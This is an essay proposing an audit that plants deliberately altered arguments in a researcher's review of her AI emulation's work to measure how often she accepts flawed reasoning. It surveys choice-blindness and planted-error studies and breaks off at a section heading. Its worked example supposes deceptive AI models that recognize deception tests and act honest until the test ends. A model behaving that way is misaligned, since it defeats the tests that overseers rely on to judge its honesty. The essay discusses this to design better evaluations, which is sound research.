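# Planting altered arguments in a researcher's review of emulated work to measure false acceptance

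## Why a researcher's approval of their own emulation needs testing

Here, an emulation is an AI system built to reason and write as one particular researcher, called the original, would. Builders usually start from a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives). They either train it further on the researcher's papers, posts and letters or supply those writings along with each question. Since the original is alive, the obvious check is to show them what the emulation wrote and ask whether they agree. To find out how far to trust that check, builders can mix deliberately altered arguments into the review and count how many the original accepts.

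A hypothetical researcher has spent ten years studying how AI systems might deceive the people who train them, and has never written about liability law. Someone asks her emulation whether strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even when they were not careless, would make AI developers more cautious. The emulation writes a page arguing that damages deter a developer only up to the point of bankruptcy, and that the worst accidents would cost far more than any developer owns. It concludes that strict liability alone does little about the worst accidents, so the law should also make developers insure against them. She reads the page and says that it is what she thinks.

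A researcher who approves a page her emulation wrote about insurance might have reached the same conclusion herself in an afternoon. But she had no view on insurance before she read the page, so she has nothing to compare it with, and the page is sensible and sounds like her. Suppose the page had kept the same premises but concluded that courts should cap damages at what a developer can pay, since nobody can collect the rest. That conclusion gives up the deterrence that the argument was about. If she would have approved that page too, her approval of the first is little evidence that she would have reached its conclusion herself.

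### Why people want emulated researchers

Much of the interest in emulating researchers comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually intend. The field has few experienced researchers, and many of them think time is short. The proposal is to collect everything a researcher has written, train the best available model on it, and repeat this whenever a better model comes out. The replica could look for holes in a plan to confine a dangerous AI system, or criticize a newcomer's solution at any hour. One early suggestion for quality control was to ask the emulation and the researcher the same questions, compare their answers, and have the researcher rate how good a substitute the model is.

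A later post, *why there is still one instance of eliezer yudkowsky*, named after one of the founders of the field, makes the case more urgently. It argues that with so little time left, replicas that speed up alignment research by orders of magnitude may be the only way to finish it before AI matches human abilities across the board. A commenter who often asks language models to criticize drafts in Yudkowsky's voice said the answers lack the unusual insight that the real Yudkowsky often supplies.

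The alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, ranks simulating alignment researchers as the best of the field's naive plans. Simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have done, and they can work faster. His objection is that a model that repeats what a researcher has already written is no help. Useful output has to go well beyond the existing writings, and nobody knows how far a model can go before its output stops being a good guide to what that person would have written. The most valuable output also has no published answer to check it against, so the researcher's own verdict can look like the only evidence available, but this is also the output that the researcher has the least basis for judging.

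Alexey Turchin's *Sideloading* (2024) describes a model of himself that he built from lists of facts, diaries and chat logs. His method uses the person's feedback both to improve the model and to help grade it, with no separate check on that feedback. He rated his model at 70% on facts about his life, 20% on style and personality, and near zero on brilliant insights. When he asked it what it would tell the readers of an internet forum, its answer included the claim that he had been thinking about AI risk since the 1990s, which he knew was false. Another line, about the weirdness of reality, surprised him, and he was not sure whether he would say it. He could check the biographical claim against his memory, but he had no such record for the idea. He left the question open, though another reviewer might have approved the line.

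### How people have tested emulations so far

Most tests of an emulation ask people other than the person emulated to judge it. The best-known example used GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett and the model answered ten philosophical questions, and people tried to pick out Dennett's answer to each from a set that included four of the model's. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked correctly 51% of the time, against 20% by chance. The researchers had expected at least 80%, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, and readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts.

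Judges who know the person are harder to fool. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), seven acquaintances of one volunteer chose the volunteer's real replies more often than any simulation's, while five strangers chose some of the simulations at least as often as the real replies. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which a friend of the paper's lead author chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players and then says which one is the author. In ten rounds, the players were an AI imitation and another friend pretending to be him, and the judges picked the AI in seven. In twenty rounds, the AI played against the lead author himself, and the judges correctly picked him in thirteen. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance.

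Even a clear win would have been weak evidence about reasoning, because the players were discussing such things as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In an earlier series of rounds between humans only, Wellyanto and colleagues found that people relied mostly on word choice, typing habits and signs of conscientiousness and extraversion, and rarely on values or preferences. An emulation can also match a person's voice without matching their judgment. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), a study of AI stand-ins that rehearse meetings on their owner's behalf, making the stand-in sound like its owner lowered its accuracy.

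*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares people's answers directly with those of their "digital twins", without using judges. Each twin was built from one ordinary person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. In 19 new studies, people and their twins separately answered the same questions. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between person and twin averaged about 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins reproduced the differences between people perfectly, and 0 that they captured none of them. On a measure of closeness that runs up to 1, the twins scored 0.748, while the model behind them scored 0.734 when given no personal information.

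This is a fair test for survey questions, where an answer is a point on a scale and the distance between two answers is meaningful, but not for arguments. If the researcher in the liability case wrote her own page, it would certainly differ from the emulation's, but the difference would not show whether she rejects the emulation's page, because she might prefer it to her own.

The closest attempt on actual research has the same problem, since none of the emulated researchers judged the results. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered the papers of 217 AI researchers and held back those on each researcher's most recent topic. They gave language models the earlier papers and had them work on the new topic as that researcher would. A model scored the results against the papers the researchers had published on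 that topic and the habits of thought in their earlier work, and three senior PhD students read a sample. Of 100 attempts by GPT-5.1, a model now about a year old, the students judged that 2 carried over the researcher's way of thinking and 51 simply imitated past work. This is discouraging, though a published paper is only one of the directions its author might have been happy to pursue.

Researchers have occasionally judged models of themselves. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and the team trained a separate idea generator on each person's ratings. Each researcher then compared new ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model. One preferred the personal generator in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, close to an even split. The comparison also measured only which idea they liked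 better, and people often like ideas they would never have argued for.

Dennett came closer to reviewing his own emulation. He told Vice that most of the machine answers were pretty good, that a few were nonsense or plainly got his views wrong, and that a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado." He didn't approve everything, but the failures he mentioned were obvious. Nobody had planted a well-written answer in his style with one wrong step, so nobody knows whether he would have approved that too.

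### What the approval is missing

A reviewer's approval is good evidence only if they would have rejected something wrong. None of these tests measured whether they would, and there is some reason to worry that they wouldn't. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-written version until it satisfied them. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may have been right, since many people have clear opinions but write badly. But without testing them on a paragraph that was deliberately made wrong, we can't tell whether they recognized their opinions or agreed too easily. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been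 swapped for another, suggest that easy agreement is a real possibility. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu found that participants failed to notice 91% of swaps when choosing between AI-written texts.

That 91% doesn't necessarily apply to a researcher reading closely about matters she cares about. She might accept one altered argument in twenty, or more than half. Her rate has to be measured, because neither her confidence in her own verdicts nor her reputation for care is enough to establish it.

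### The audit and its terms

The audit measures it inside the same review that produces the approvals. It has five steps.

1. Someone other than the original takes real arguments and changes each one so that the original should not accept it, as with the cap on damages. Before the review begins, this person writes down what they changed and why acceptance would be wrong. That record is the answer key.
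2. They mix the altered arguments with unaltered ones, some by the original and some by the emulation, so that only the content can give an altered argument away.
3. The original reads every item and accepts or rejects it.
4. The person running the audit scores the verdicts against the answer key and works out the two error rates defined below.
5. They use those rates to read the verdicts on the emulation's genuine work. This step relies on the transfer assumption, which is that the original accepts the emulation's own errors about as often as the planted alterations.

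The review therefore contains three types of item.

| Item | What it is | Verdict it should get | What the wrong verdict adds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own item | An argument the original really made, shown unaltered | Accept, unless the original has since changed their mind | False-rejection rate |
| Emulated item | An argument the emulation really produced, shown unaltered | Unknown, since this is what the review is meant to find out | Neither rate directly |
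| Altered item | An own or emulated argument, deliberately changed | Reject, for the reason in the answer key | False-acceptance rate |

An emulated item is faithful if the researcher being emulated would endorse it after adequate reflection, so a quick approval is not enough to establish faithfulness. The researcher's verdict in the review is evidence about faithfulness, but they may accept an unfaithful item or reject a faithful one.

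The false-acceptance rate is the share of altered items that the researcher accepts. If she reviews 20 altered items and accepts 6, her rate is 30%. The share of bad items among the emulated items she accepted can differ from this rate, because it also depends on how much of the emulation's work was faithful. That share would be 0% if everything the emulation wrote was faithful, however careless she was, and 100% if nothing it wrote was faithful.

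The false-rejection rate is the share of items deserving acceptance that the original researcher rejects. It is needed because a reviewer who rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero. Approval is informative when the researcher accepts arguments that deserve it much more often than altered ones. A researcher who accepts 90% of her own items and 85% of the altered ones is hardly telling them apart.

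People have tried parts of this procedure separately. Wu planted substitutions and counted how many the reviewers caught, but the reviewers were judging unfamiliar AI text, not a model of themselves. Dennett and the two PhD researchers judged models built from their own work or ratings, but none of the outputs had been altered. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on an emulated researcher. So there is no typical false-acceptance rate to use, and anyone who wants to rely on a researcher's approval will have to measure that researcher's rate.

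## What experiments show about accepting altered arguments as one's own

For about twenty years, psychologists have been secretly swapping people's choices and answers and counting how often anyone objects. People noticed between about a tenth and more than half of the swaps, depending on the experiment. The rates differ partly because the experimenters swapped different things and partly because some were more generous in what they counted as noticing. Both differences affect how far the results apply to an audit.

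### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, reported the experiment that gave choice blindness its name. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, each with a copy of the other hidden behind it, and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter instead slid over the hidden copy of the rejected photograph and covered the chosen one with his sleeve. The participant then picked up the face they had rejected and had to explain why they preferred it.

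The experimenters counted a swap as noticed immediately if the participant showed any surprise or doubt while it happened. Afterwards they asked each participant a series of increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick. They let anyone who then claimed to have noticed pick out the suspicious photographs. They excluded two of the 120 participants, who had seen through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these immediately, or 13%. Including every later claim, even from people who also picked out unswapped photographs, raised the figure to at most 26%.

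Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or unlimited time to choose between two faces. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but they immediately caught no more than 27%, even when the two faces were quite different. Overall, the similarity of the faces did not affect how many swaps participants noticed.

The explanations are the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to judge an approval by the reasons given for it. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those given after a swap just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had really chosen, such as by praising a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn. The experimenters described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing,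 and 84% of them said they would have caught it.

Still, a preference between two strangers' faces is very weak. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this objection soon afterwards, according to *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020). They wanted to see the effect with moral views, which people should find harder to give up.

### Reversed moral and political answers

The same research group used a trick clipboard in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper.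 When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off the page, exposing a second set of statements. Two of the statements that participants then discussed now had the opposite meaning, but the ratings beside them were unchanged. A person who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

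The experimenter asked participants to read some of their answers aloud, summed up each position in a question ("so you do agree that ...?"), and asked for their reasons. Participants caught 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed issues, counting both corrections on the spot and suspicions reported afterwards. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued, at least once, for the opposite of what they had first marked.

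Participants with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to catch its reversal. But participants still missed 31.4% of the reversals on statements they had rated 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better than anyone else.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish general election. The survey covered twelve issues that divided the two main coalitions. While a participant filled it in, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. The 113 participants in this condition had an average of 6.8 answers altered, and the experimenter asked them to justify about four of those. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers. Nearly half (47%) corrected nothing, and only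 one person suspected tampering. The others who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Participants who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, corrected no more than the rest.

It isn't clear why the voters noticed so many fewer of the changes than the people in the park did. The park survey changed the wording of the statements people had rated, while the election survey changed their marks. If that difference is the reason, the park result is the better guide to an audit, which also alters wording. But neither survey asked people to recognize an argument. Participants had marked sentences someone else wrote, and they came up with their reasons only after the change.

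### One's own argument shown as another person's

The closest precedent for an audit used arguments that the participants had written. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues recruited 237 people online and gave them five syllogisms, which are short problems about what follows from given premises. Each problem left one premise unstated. For example, "no reptiles are warm-blooded, so no snakes are" assumes that snakes are reptiles. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice in writing.

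The participants then went through the same problems again. This time, they saw a reminder of their earlier answer next to a different answer and explanation, supposedly from another participant, and they could change their minds. For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the experimenters had written the other explanation. It defended the most common mistake if the participant had been right, and the correct answer if they had been wrong.

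In the remaining problem, always the fourth, the experimenters presented the participant's own argument as someone else's. Suppose she had chosen answer B and written two lines in its favour. The experimenters told her that she had chosen D and somebody else had chosen B, and they presented her own two lines as that person's explanation. She could keep D, which she had never chosen, or accept her own argument for B. The experimenters attributed a wrong answer to participants who had originally been right, and the right answer to those who had been wrong.

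When the experimenters explained the trick at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. This is much higher than the 13% for faces, but the measure is much looser because it counts anyone who said yes after hearing what had happened. Only 32% of those who said yes could name the right problem, and guessing among the five would be right 20% of the time. Counting only those who named the right problem gives a detection rate of 17%. That is probably too low, since a person can notice a swap and forget which problem it was in, so the true figure must lie between 17% and 53%.

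Trouche and colleagues used the higher figure to make sure everyone left in the analysis had been fooled. Of those 108 people, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they had never given. They rejected their own arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than their arguments for right ones (41%).

This seems promising for reviewing, since it suggests that people judge an argument more critically when they think someone else wrote it. But some of the difference may have another cause. Participants who had written a bad argument were comparing it with a correct answer they believed was theirs, so they could have kept that answer because it looked right, without finding the flaw in the argument.

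A second experiment, with 174 new participants, checked whether people had done better only because they were seeing the problems again. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer, and only then went through the swap. Writing an argument did little to improve their answers. On the problem that the experimenters would later manipulate, participants kept 141 of their 164 intuitive answers, and they abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% and 17%). The other results were similar to those of the first experiment. This time 46% said they had noticed the swap, of whom 40% could name the problem. Those who hadn't noticed rejected their own argument 58% of the time, again more often when it was for a wrong answer (69%) than for a right one (43%). Telling half the participants that they would be paid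 whatever they said about noticing made little difference, so fear of losing the money doesn't explain why so many people said they had noticed nothing.

The participants most relevant to an audit are those who had answered correctly, because a typical altered item replaces a sound step with an unsound one. They noticed the swap more often: 64% said they had spotted it in the first experiment and 61% in the second, compared with 41% and 30% of those who had answered wrongly. Perhaps people who have understood a problem remember their answer better, or were paying more attention throughout. It may also be easier to disown a wrong answer than a right one.

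Even so, more than a third of the people who had solved the problem failed to notice that the experimenters had given them a wrong answer. Some of them changed back after reading their own argument. The paper's figures imply that about 15% of the people who had been right in the first experiment, and 17% in the second, kept a wrong answer they had never given. These people had their own correct argument in front of them, whereas a researcher reading an altered item has only the altered version, so she may do worse.

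### Whether the label made the difference

The syllogism experiments don't show whether people read an argument more critically because it is attributed to someone else. Whenever participants saw their own argument under another person's name, it also supported a conclusion that they thought they had rejected, so they may have been critical because of the name or because they disagreed. The experiments are therefore not evidence that an audit should present everything as somebody else's work to make the original researcher read it more critically.

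Trouche and colleagues think that people examine an argument closely when they dislike its conclusion and only glance over it when they agree, whoever wrote it. To separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of authorship, an experimenter would have to show some people their own argument under another person's name while leaving their original answer in place. The experiments had no such group. Such a group would resemble an audit more closely, since emulations are built to reach conclusions that the original researcher likes. If disagreement is what made people more critical in the syllogism experiments, telling the researcher that a stranger wrote the page might not make her more careful.

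The evidence on the effect of labels is better for numbers. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which Harvey and Harries asked people to combine forecasts from four advisers. One forecast was either the participant's own earlier forecast or another person's, and in each case the experimenters sometimes labelled it as the participant's and sometimes as the other person's. People gave it less weight only when it was another person's and was labelled that way. When another person's forecast was labelled as their own, they treated it like their own.

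In four experiments, Trouche and colleagues had people estimate life expectancy in eight countries. For one or two of the countries, they showed participants a false answer as their own earlier estimate and presented their real estimate as someone else's advice. Between 16% and 32% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. The others moved, on average, only 22% to 39% of the way towards their real estimate, so they mostly favoured the answer they had been told was theirs.

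The effect may be weaker for arguments, because an argument gives a reader much more to judge besides the label than a number does. But the effect is still a good reason not to treat the original researcher's acceptance of an altered item as a judgement of its content alone if she was told the item was her own work.

### AI text and the memory of who wrote it

The experiment with swapped AI responses resembles an audit more in its material than in its task. Wu asked 50 people recruited online to compare twenty pairs of AI responses each and pick the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed participants the response they had turned down, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

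The justifications show that missing a swap can mean quite different things. Wu had language models sort all 200 justifications and checked the results by hand.

| What the justification drew on | Number of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |
| The response that the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
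| An explicit objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the substituted text. In one of these, a participant had picked a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet and praised it as specific and accurate. A third of the justifications described the original text, which had been replaced, and some of those participants may have sensed that something was wrong without mentioning it (covert detection). The largest group of justifications was vague enough to fit almost any response.

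The 91% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people accept an argument they should have refused. It is probably also high because the participants didn't care much about the choices. Their preferences matched the ones already recorded for the same pairs only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

A researcher who reviews her emulation's work may not be sure what she wrote herself, particularly if she has used AI to write before. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well 184 people remembered which work was their own. Participants came up with five ideas for each of eight practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the sea, and later wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot's help with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the experimenters showed them the sentences and asked where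 each idea and sentence had come from.

When participants had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves, they correctly said the idea was theirs 92% of the time. When they had written the sentence but the chatbot had supplied the idea, they were right only 38% of the time, usually claiming the idea as their own. That is worse than guessing between the two possible answers, so they were not just forgetting. Their confidence averaged about 80%, and for the chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

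The experimenters had also mixed in sentences that the participants had never seen. When such a sentence was about a problem they had worked on, participants said they remembered working on it 39% of the time, even though each of these sentences contained a made-up proper name to help people tell it apart. One of them proposed "AquaClean" kelp, genetically modified to collect microplastics.

In an audit, therefore, the original's feeling that she wrote something is weak evidence that she did. An emulation built from her papers will write about familiar problems in a familiar voice, and both make false recognition more likely. Whoever prepares the own items should take them from dated documents rather than rely on her to identify them.

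### What carries over to an expert reviewing arguments

Participants in the swap experiments had no reason to expect a trick. An original who has agreed to an audit will usually have reason to expect altered arguments, which should help her notice them. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their participants would have caught the swapped faces immediately if the task had been to look for swaps. The low detection rates from surprise experiments therefore don't predict how well a reviewer who is on her guard will do. How much to tell her beforehand is a separate question.

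A strong prior view helps people notice alterations. Besides the clipboard survey, Strandberg reports an experiment with deliberately divisive political statements in which participants corrected 58.4% of the alterations, and corrected more when their original answer was more extreme. Asking how important the issue was to them, or how certain they were, did not improve predictions of whether they would correct an alteration. Strandberg also mentions a study in which children noticed 80% of the swaps when choosing between brands of chocolate, which they know well and care about.

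A researcher could catch most alterations to her own papers and still accept similar mistakes about liability law, a subject on which she had no prior view.

The evidence on expertise is thinner. Some of Strandberg's participants were politicians or political commentators, and they too failed to correct altered answers, which shows that experts can miss them but not how often. In the clipboard survey, politically active people were better at catching reversals on news issues than reversals of principles, so familiarity with the specific question may matter more than general involvement. Neither result shows how well someone whose job is to find flaws in arguments would do. It is encouraging that people who had solved the syllogisms detected alterations more often, and that Strandberg's participants who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers corrected more of them. A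 good researcher would probably do well on such a test. But someone who is good at syllogisms can still be careless with a long argument whose conclusion she likes.

More time helped in the face experiment, though it compared a few seconds with unlimited time, for a choice that takes most people only moments. Making people explain themselves has also helped a little. In one of the studies in Strandberg's thesis, participants who had to give reasons for their answers corrected 54.5% of the alterations, against 44.6% for those who only had to read the answers back. None of the experiments described here gave participants an afternoon with a ten-page argument. With that task, the original could do better or worse than they did, because she has more time to find the altered step but it is a much smaller part of what she reads. The participants usually faced a complete reversal in a sentence or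 two.

None of the swap experiments above varied what participants stood to lose by missing a swap. The title of *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* states a related finding, although self-relevance is not quite the same as having something at stake. In *This is the person you selected*, Sauerland (2014) describes a criminal case in which a miscommunication over an eyewitness's identification was discovered only on appeal two years later, when the defendant's solicitor went back to the tapes. High stakes evidently didn't prevent that mistake, but a single case can't show whether they make such mistakes rarer. The original may care a great deal about what goes out under her name and still have little to lose from one wrong verdict among forty.

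In the experiments above, the swap came seconds or minutes after the original choice or argument. The AI memory study waited a week, but it tested people's memory of sources and altered no arguments. An item the original researcher wrote herself might be ten years old. By then she may have forgotten the details, and will have to judge an altered version by whether the reasoning holds up and whether she still agrees with it.

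The audit is more informative if the researcher has forgotten the paper, because she can then catch an altered step only by noticing that it doesn't follow, as she will need to do with the emulation's work. If she catches an alteration to last month's paper because she remembers the original sentence, that memory won't help her review emulated items she has never seen. Altered items from her own work should therefore come from older or less familiar writing where possible. Altered emulated items avoid the problem if she hasn't read the unaltered versions.

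## Writing the altered arguments and fixing the answer key

Before altering an argument, whoever prepares the items has to decide why accepting it would be a mistake. The argument can be invalid, meaning that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, or it can be valid but rest on a premise that the person being emulated doesn't believe.

A researcher who accepts an invalid argument has failed to check it for a fault that any competent colleague could find without knowing whose argument it was supposed to be. She can also wrongly accept a valid argument that she doesn't believe, because she fails to notice that it isn't her view. A colleague who had never read her work might reasonably accept the same argument. Accepting an item therefore has to mean endorsing it as her own position. If the review only asked whether each argument was good, she could truthfully say yes to an argument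 she would never make.

Checking and recognition need separate false-acceptance rates because a combined rate can hide which one the researcher is bad at. Suppose a review contains 12 invalid arguments and 12 valid ones that conflict with her views, and she accepts 8 of the 24, for a combined rate of 33%. If 1 of the 8 is invalid, she is good at finding faults but bad at recognizing her own views. If 7 are invalid, she has the opposite problem.

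The subject limits which of these the audit can test. The researcher in the liability example has never written about liability, so nobody can show that she rejects a particular view of it. Altered items on that subject therefore mostly have to be invalid arguments. The exception is an argument that relies on a general commitment she has stated elsewhere, such as that companies can't be trusted to estimate their own risks. This limit is unfortunate because she is probably most likely to accept a view that isn't hers when the subject is unfamiliar.

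The argument also has to be sound before anyone alters it. If it already contains a mistake and the researcher rejects the altered version, she may have caught that mistake and missed the planted one. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted faults only in papers accepted by major conferences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

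### Six kinds of alteration

Much of what people know about planting errors comes from tests of AI reviewers, programs that read a research paper and list its faults. The simplest change is to reverse a conclusion. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. One of the errors changed an upper bound on the energy of cosmic-ray protons to a lower bound. Reversals are easy to write and to justify in the answer key, but they are also easy to catch, because a reviewer who knows the subject may need to read only the last sentence.

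A broken inference keeps an argument's conclusion but makes a step leading to it invalid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an argument that considers only positive numbers and then states its result for all numbers. A broken inference is the best alteration for testing whether the original researcher checks the reasoning, because she can't catch it by disagreeing with the conclusion.

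A strengthened claim goes further than the premises allow. Dycke and Gurevych turned correlations into causes and removed the conditions from conditional findings. In one paper, they changed the claim that a model outperformed certain earlier methods to say that it outperformed every existing model. The change has to be large enough to make the claim clearly wrong. Their human checkers disagreed about some edits that only added the word "significant", which can be a false statistical claim or emphasis.

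Deleting a qualification has a similar effect. One of the astrophysics papers reported that neutrino searches can provide competitive limits on dark matter "for several leptonic channels", and the altered version left out that phrase. Such a deletion tests checking if the rest of the argument plainly doesn't support the broader claim, and recognition if the rest is compatible with it but the original has insisted on the qualification for years.

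Swapping a premise can keep the researcher's conclusion but support it with a reason she rejects. For example, she might think that tests for deception are unreliable because AI models can recognize them, and also have said in print that developers hardly ever train models on the tests. The altered argument could then be a valid one that the tests are unreliable because developers do train models on them.

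The last alteration is a valid argument built on a commitment she rejects, such as a view about which harms matter most or how much evidence is enough. Others in her field might find nothing wrong with it. An emulation that had learned her style and vocabulary but picked up a colleague's priorities could produce this kind of argument, so documenting her view for these items is worth the extra work.

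Typos and wrong figure numbers don't belong in the audit, though Zubeldia and colleagues included some in theirs. A proofreader can catch them, and they don't show what the original would endorse.

### One argument altered in four ways

Suppose the researcher once wrote this argument about her own subject:

1. Developers test models for deception by giving them opportunities to lie and counting the lies.
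2. A deceptive model that recognizes a test has a reason to behave honestly until it is over.
3. Current models can often recognize tests.
4. So a low count is weak evidence that a model is honest.
5. A high count is stronger evidence that a model is deceptive, because an honest model has no reason to lie during a test.
6. Developers should therefore use these tests to catch deceptive models, but not to certify honest ones.

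Each altered version changes one sentence.

| Version | Changed sentence | Entry in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reversed conclusion | 6: "Developers should therefore use these tests to certify honest models, but not to catch deceptive ones." | Invalid. Sentences 4 and 5 support the opposite recommendation. |
| B. Broken inference | 5: "A high count is stronger evidence that a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model has a reason to behave honestly during a test." | Invalid. The reason given would make lies rarer among deceptive models, so it doesn't support the claim. |
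| C. Strengthened claim | 4: "So a low count is no evidence that a model is honest." | Invalid. Models recognize tests often, not always, so the tests still catch some deceptive models. |
| D. Rejected commitment | 6: "Waiting for better evidence would cost more than any harm a deceptive model could do, so developers should release the models that pass." | Valid, but not her view. In a 2023 paper and a 2026 talk, she argued that a deceptive model could do irreparable harm, which would outweigh any cost of delay. |

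Version A is the easiest to catch. Version B is much harder because the conclusion is hers and the new reason repeats something true that the argument has already mentioned. She may also supply the missing reason herself without noticing it is gone.

Version C changes a single word, but the change matters. Suppose half of all models are honest, every honest model passes the test, and 70% of deceptive ones pass too. A pass then raises the probability that a model is honest from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or 59%, so it is weak evidence of honesty rather than no evidence.

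Only someone who knows what she thinks about irreparable harm would see the fault in version D, so the answer key has to cite where she stated that view. If she had never written about the costs of delay, version D would be unusable, no matter how confident her colleagues were that she would reject it.

### Fixing the answer key

Even experts make mistakes in answer keys. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 50 unpublished physics problems that specialists had already solved. The researchers initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in those cases the model had been right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 56 questions from another benchmark on which the model's answers were still marked wrong after up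 to five attempts. The model had made a mistake on only 3. Faults in the benchmark itself explained 13, and faults in the grading explained the other 40.

Arguments are harder to mark than physics problems. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, 2 not errors, and 5 ambiguous. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two AI models to insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. Human checkers accepted 53 of 59 errors from one model as valid, and 57 of 59 from the other. Across these checks, about 3% to 18% of the items were unfit, which is enough to spoil a small audit. If 3 of 20 altered items were really acceptable, a perfectly careful researcher who accepted only those 3 would get a false-acceptance rate of 15%.

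The unfit items had identifiable problems. Some of those in FLAWS only restated an assumption or a limitation that the paper already acknowledged. Many of those that Nguyen and colleagues found ambiguous made a claim that nothing in the paper clearly contradicted, so the claim was unsupported but not provably wrong. To filter such edits out, they had a language model answer four questions about each one:

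- Does the altered passage make sense when read alone?
- Is there something specific to judge it against?
- Does the change contradict that evidence or break the reasoning?
- Is the change only cosmetic, or does it look like a typing error?

These questions work for the audit too, with one addition. For an invalid argument, the key should identify the exact step that fails. For a valid argument that she rejects, it should cite dated evidence of her view, preferably from at least two documents, one of them recent. The emulation's statements about her views don't count, since the audit is meant to help establish whether they are accurate. If the altered argument comes from an old paper, she may have changed her mind since, so the preparer can use a newer paper as evidence that she still holds the view.

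At least two people other than the preparer should check each item. They should first read the altered argument without knowing what has changed and write down whether they would accept it. Then they should read the key entry and, where it relies on her record, the documents it cites. If any checker isn't convinced that acceptance would be wrong, the preparer should rewrite or discard the item. This matters because people often disagree about which edits are damaging. When Dycke and Gurevych asked researchers whether particular edits had made a paper less sound, agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

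A written key also makes the later scoring more reliable. In Zubeldia and colleagues' panels of AI judges, verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93 when the judges had a record of the planted error and only had to decide whether a review had found it. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the judges had to decide, without a key, whether some other criticism was justified. The second task is harder anyway, so the lack of a key may not explain the whole difference.

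Once the checkers have finished, the preparer should date the key and leave a copy with someone outside the project. Nobody should edit the key after the review begins.

#### When the original still defends an altered item

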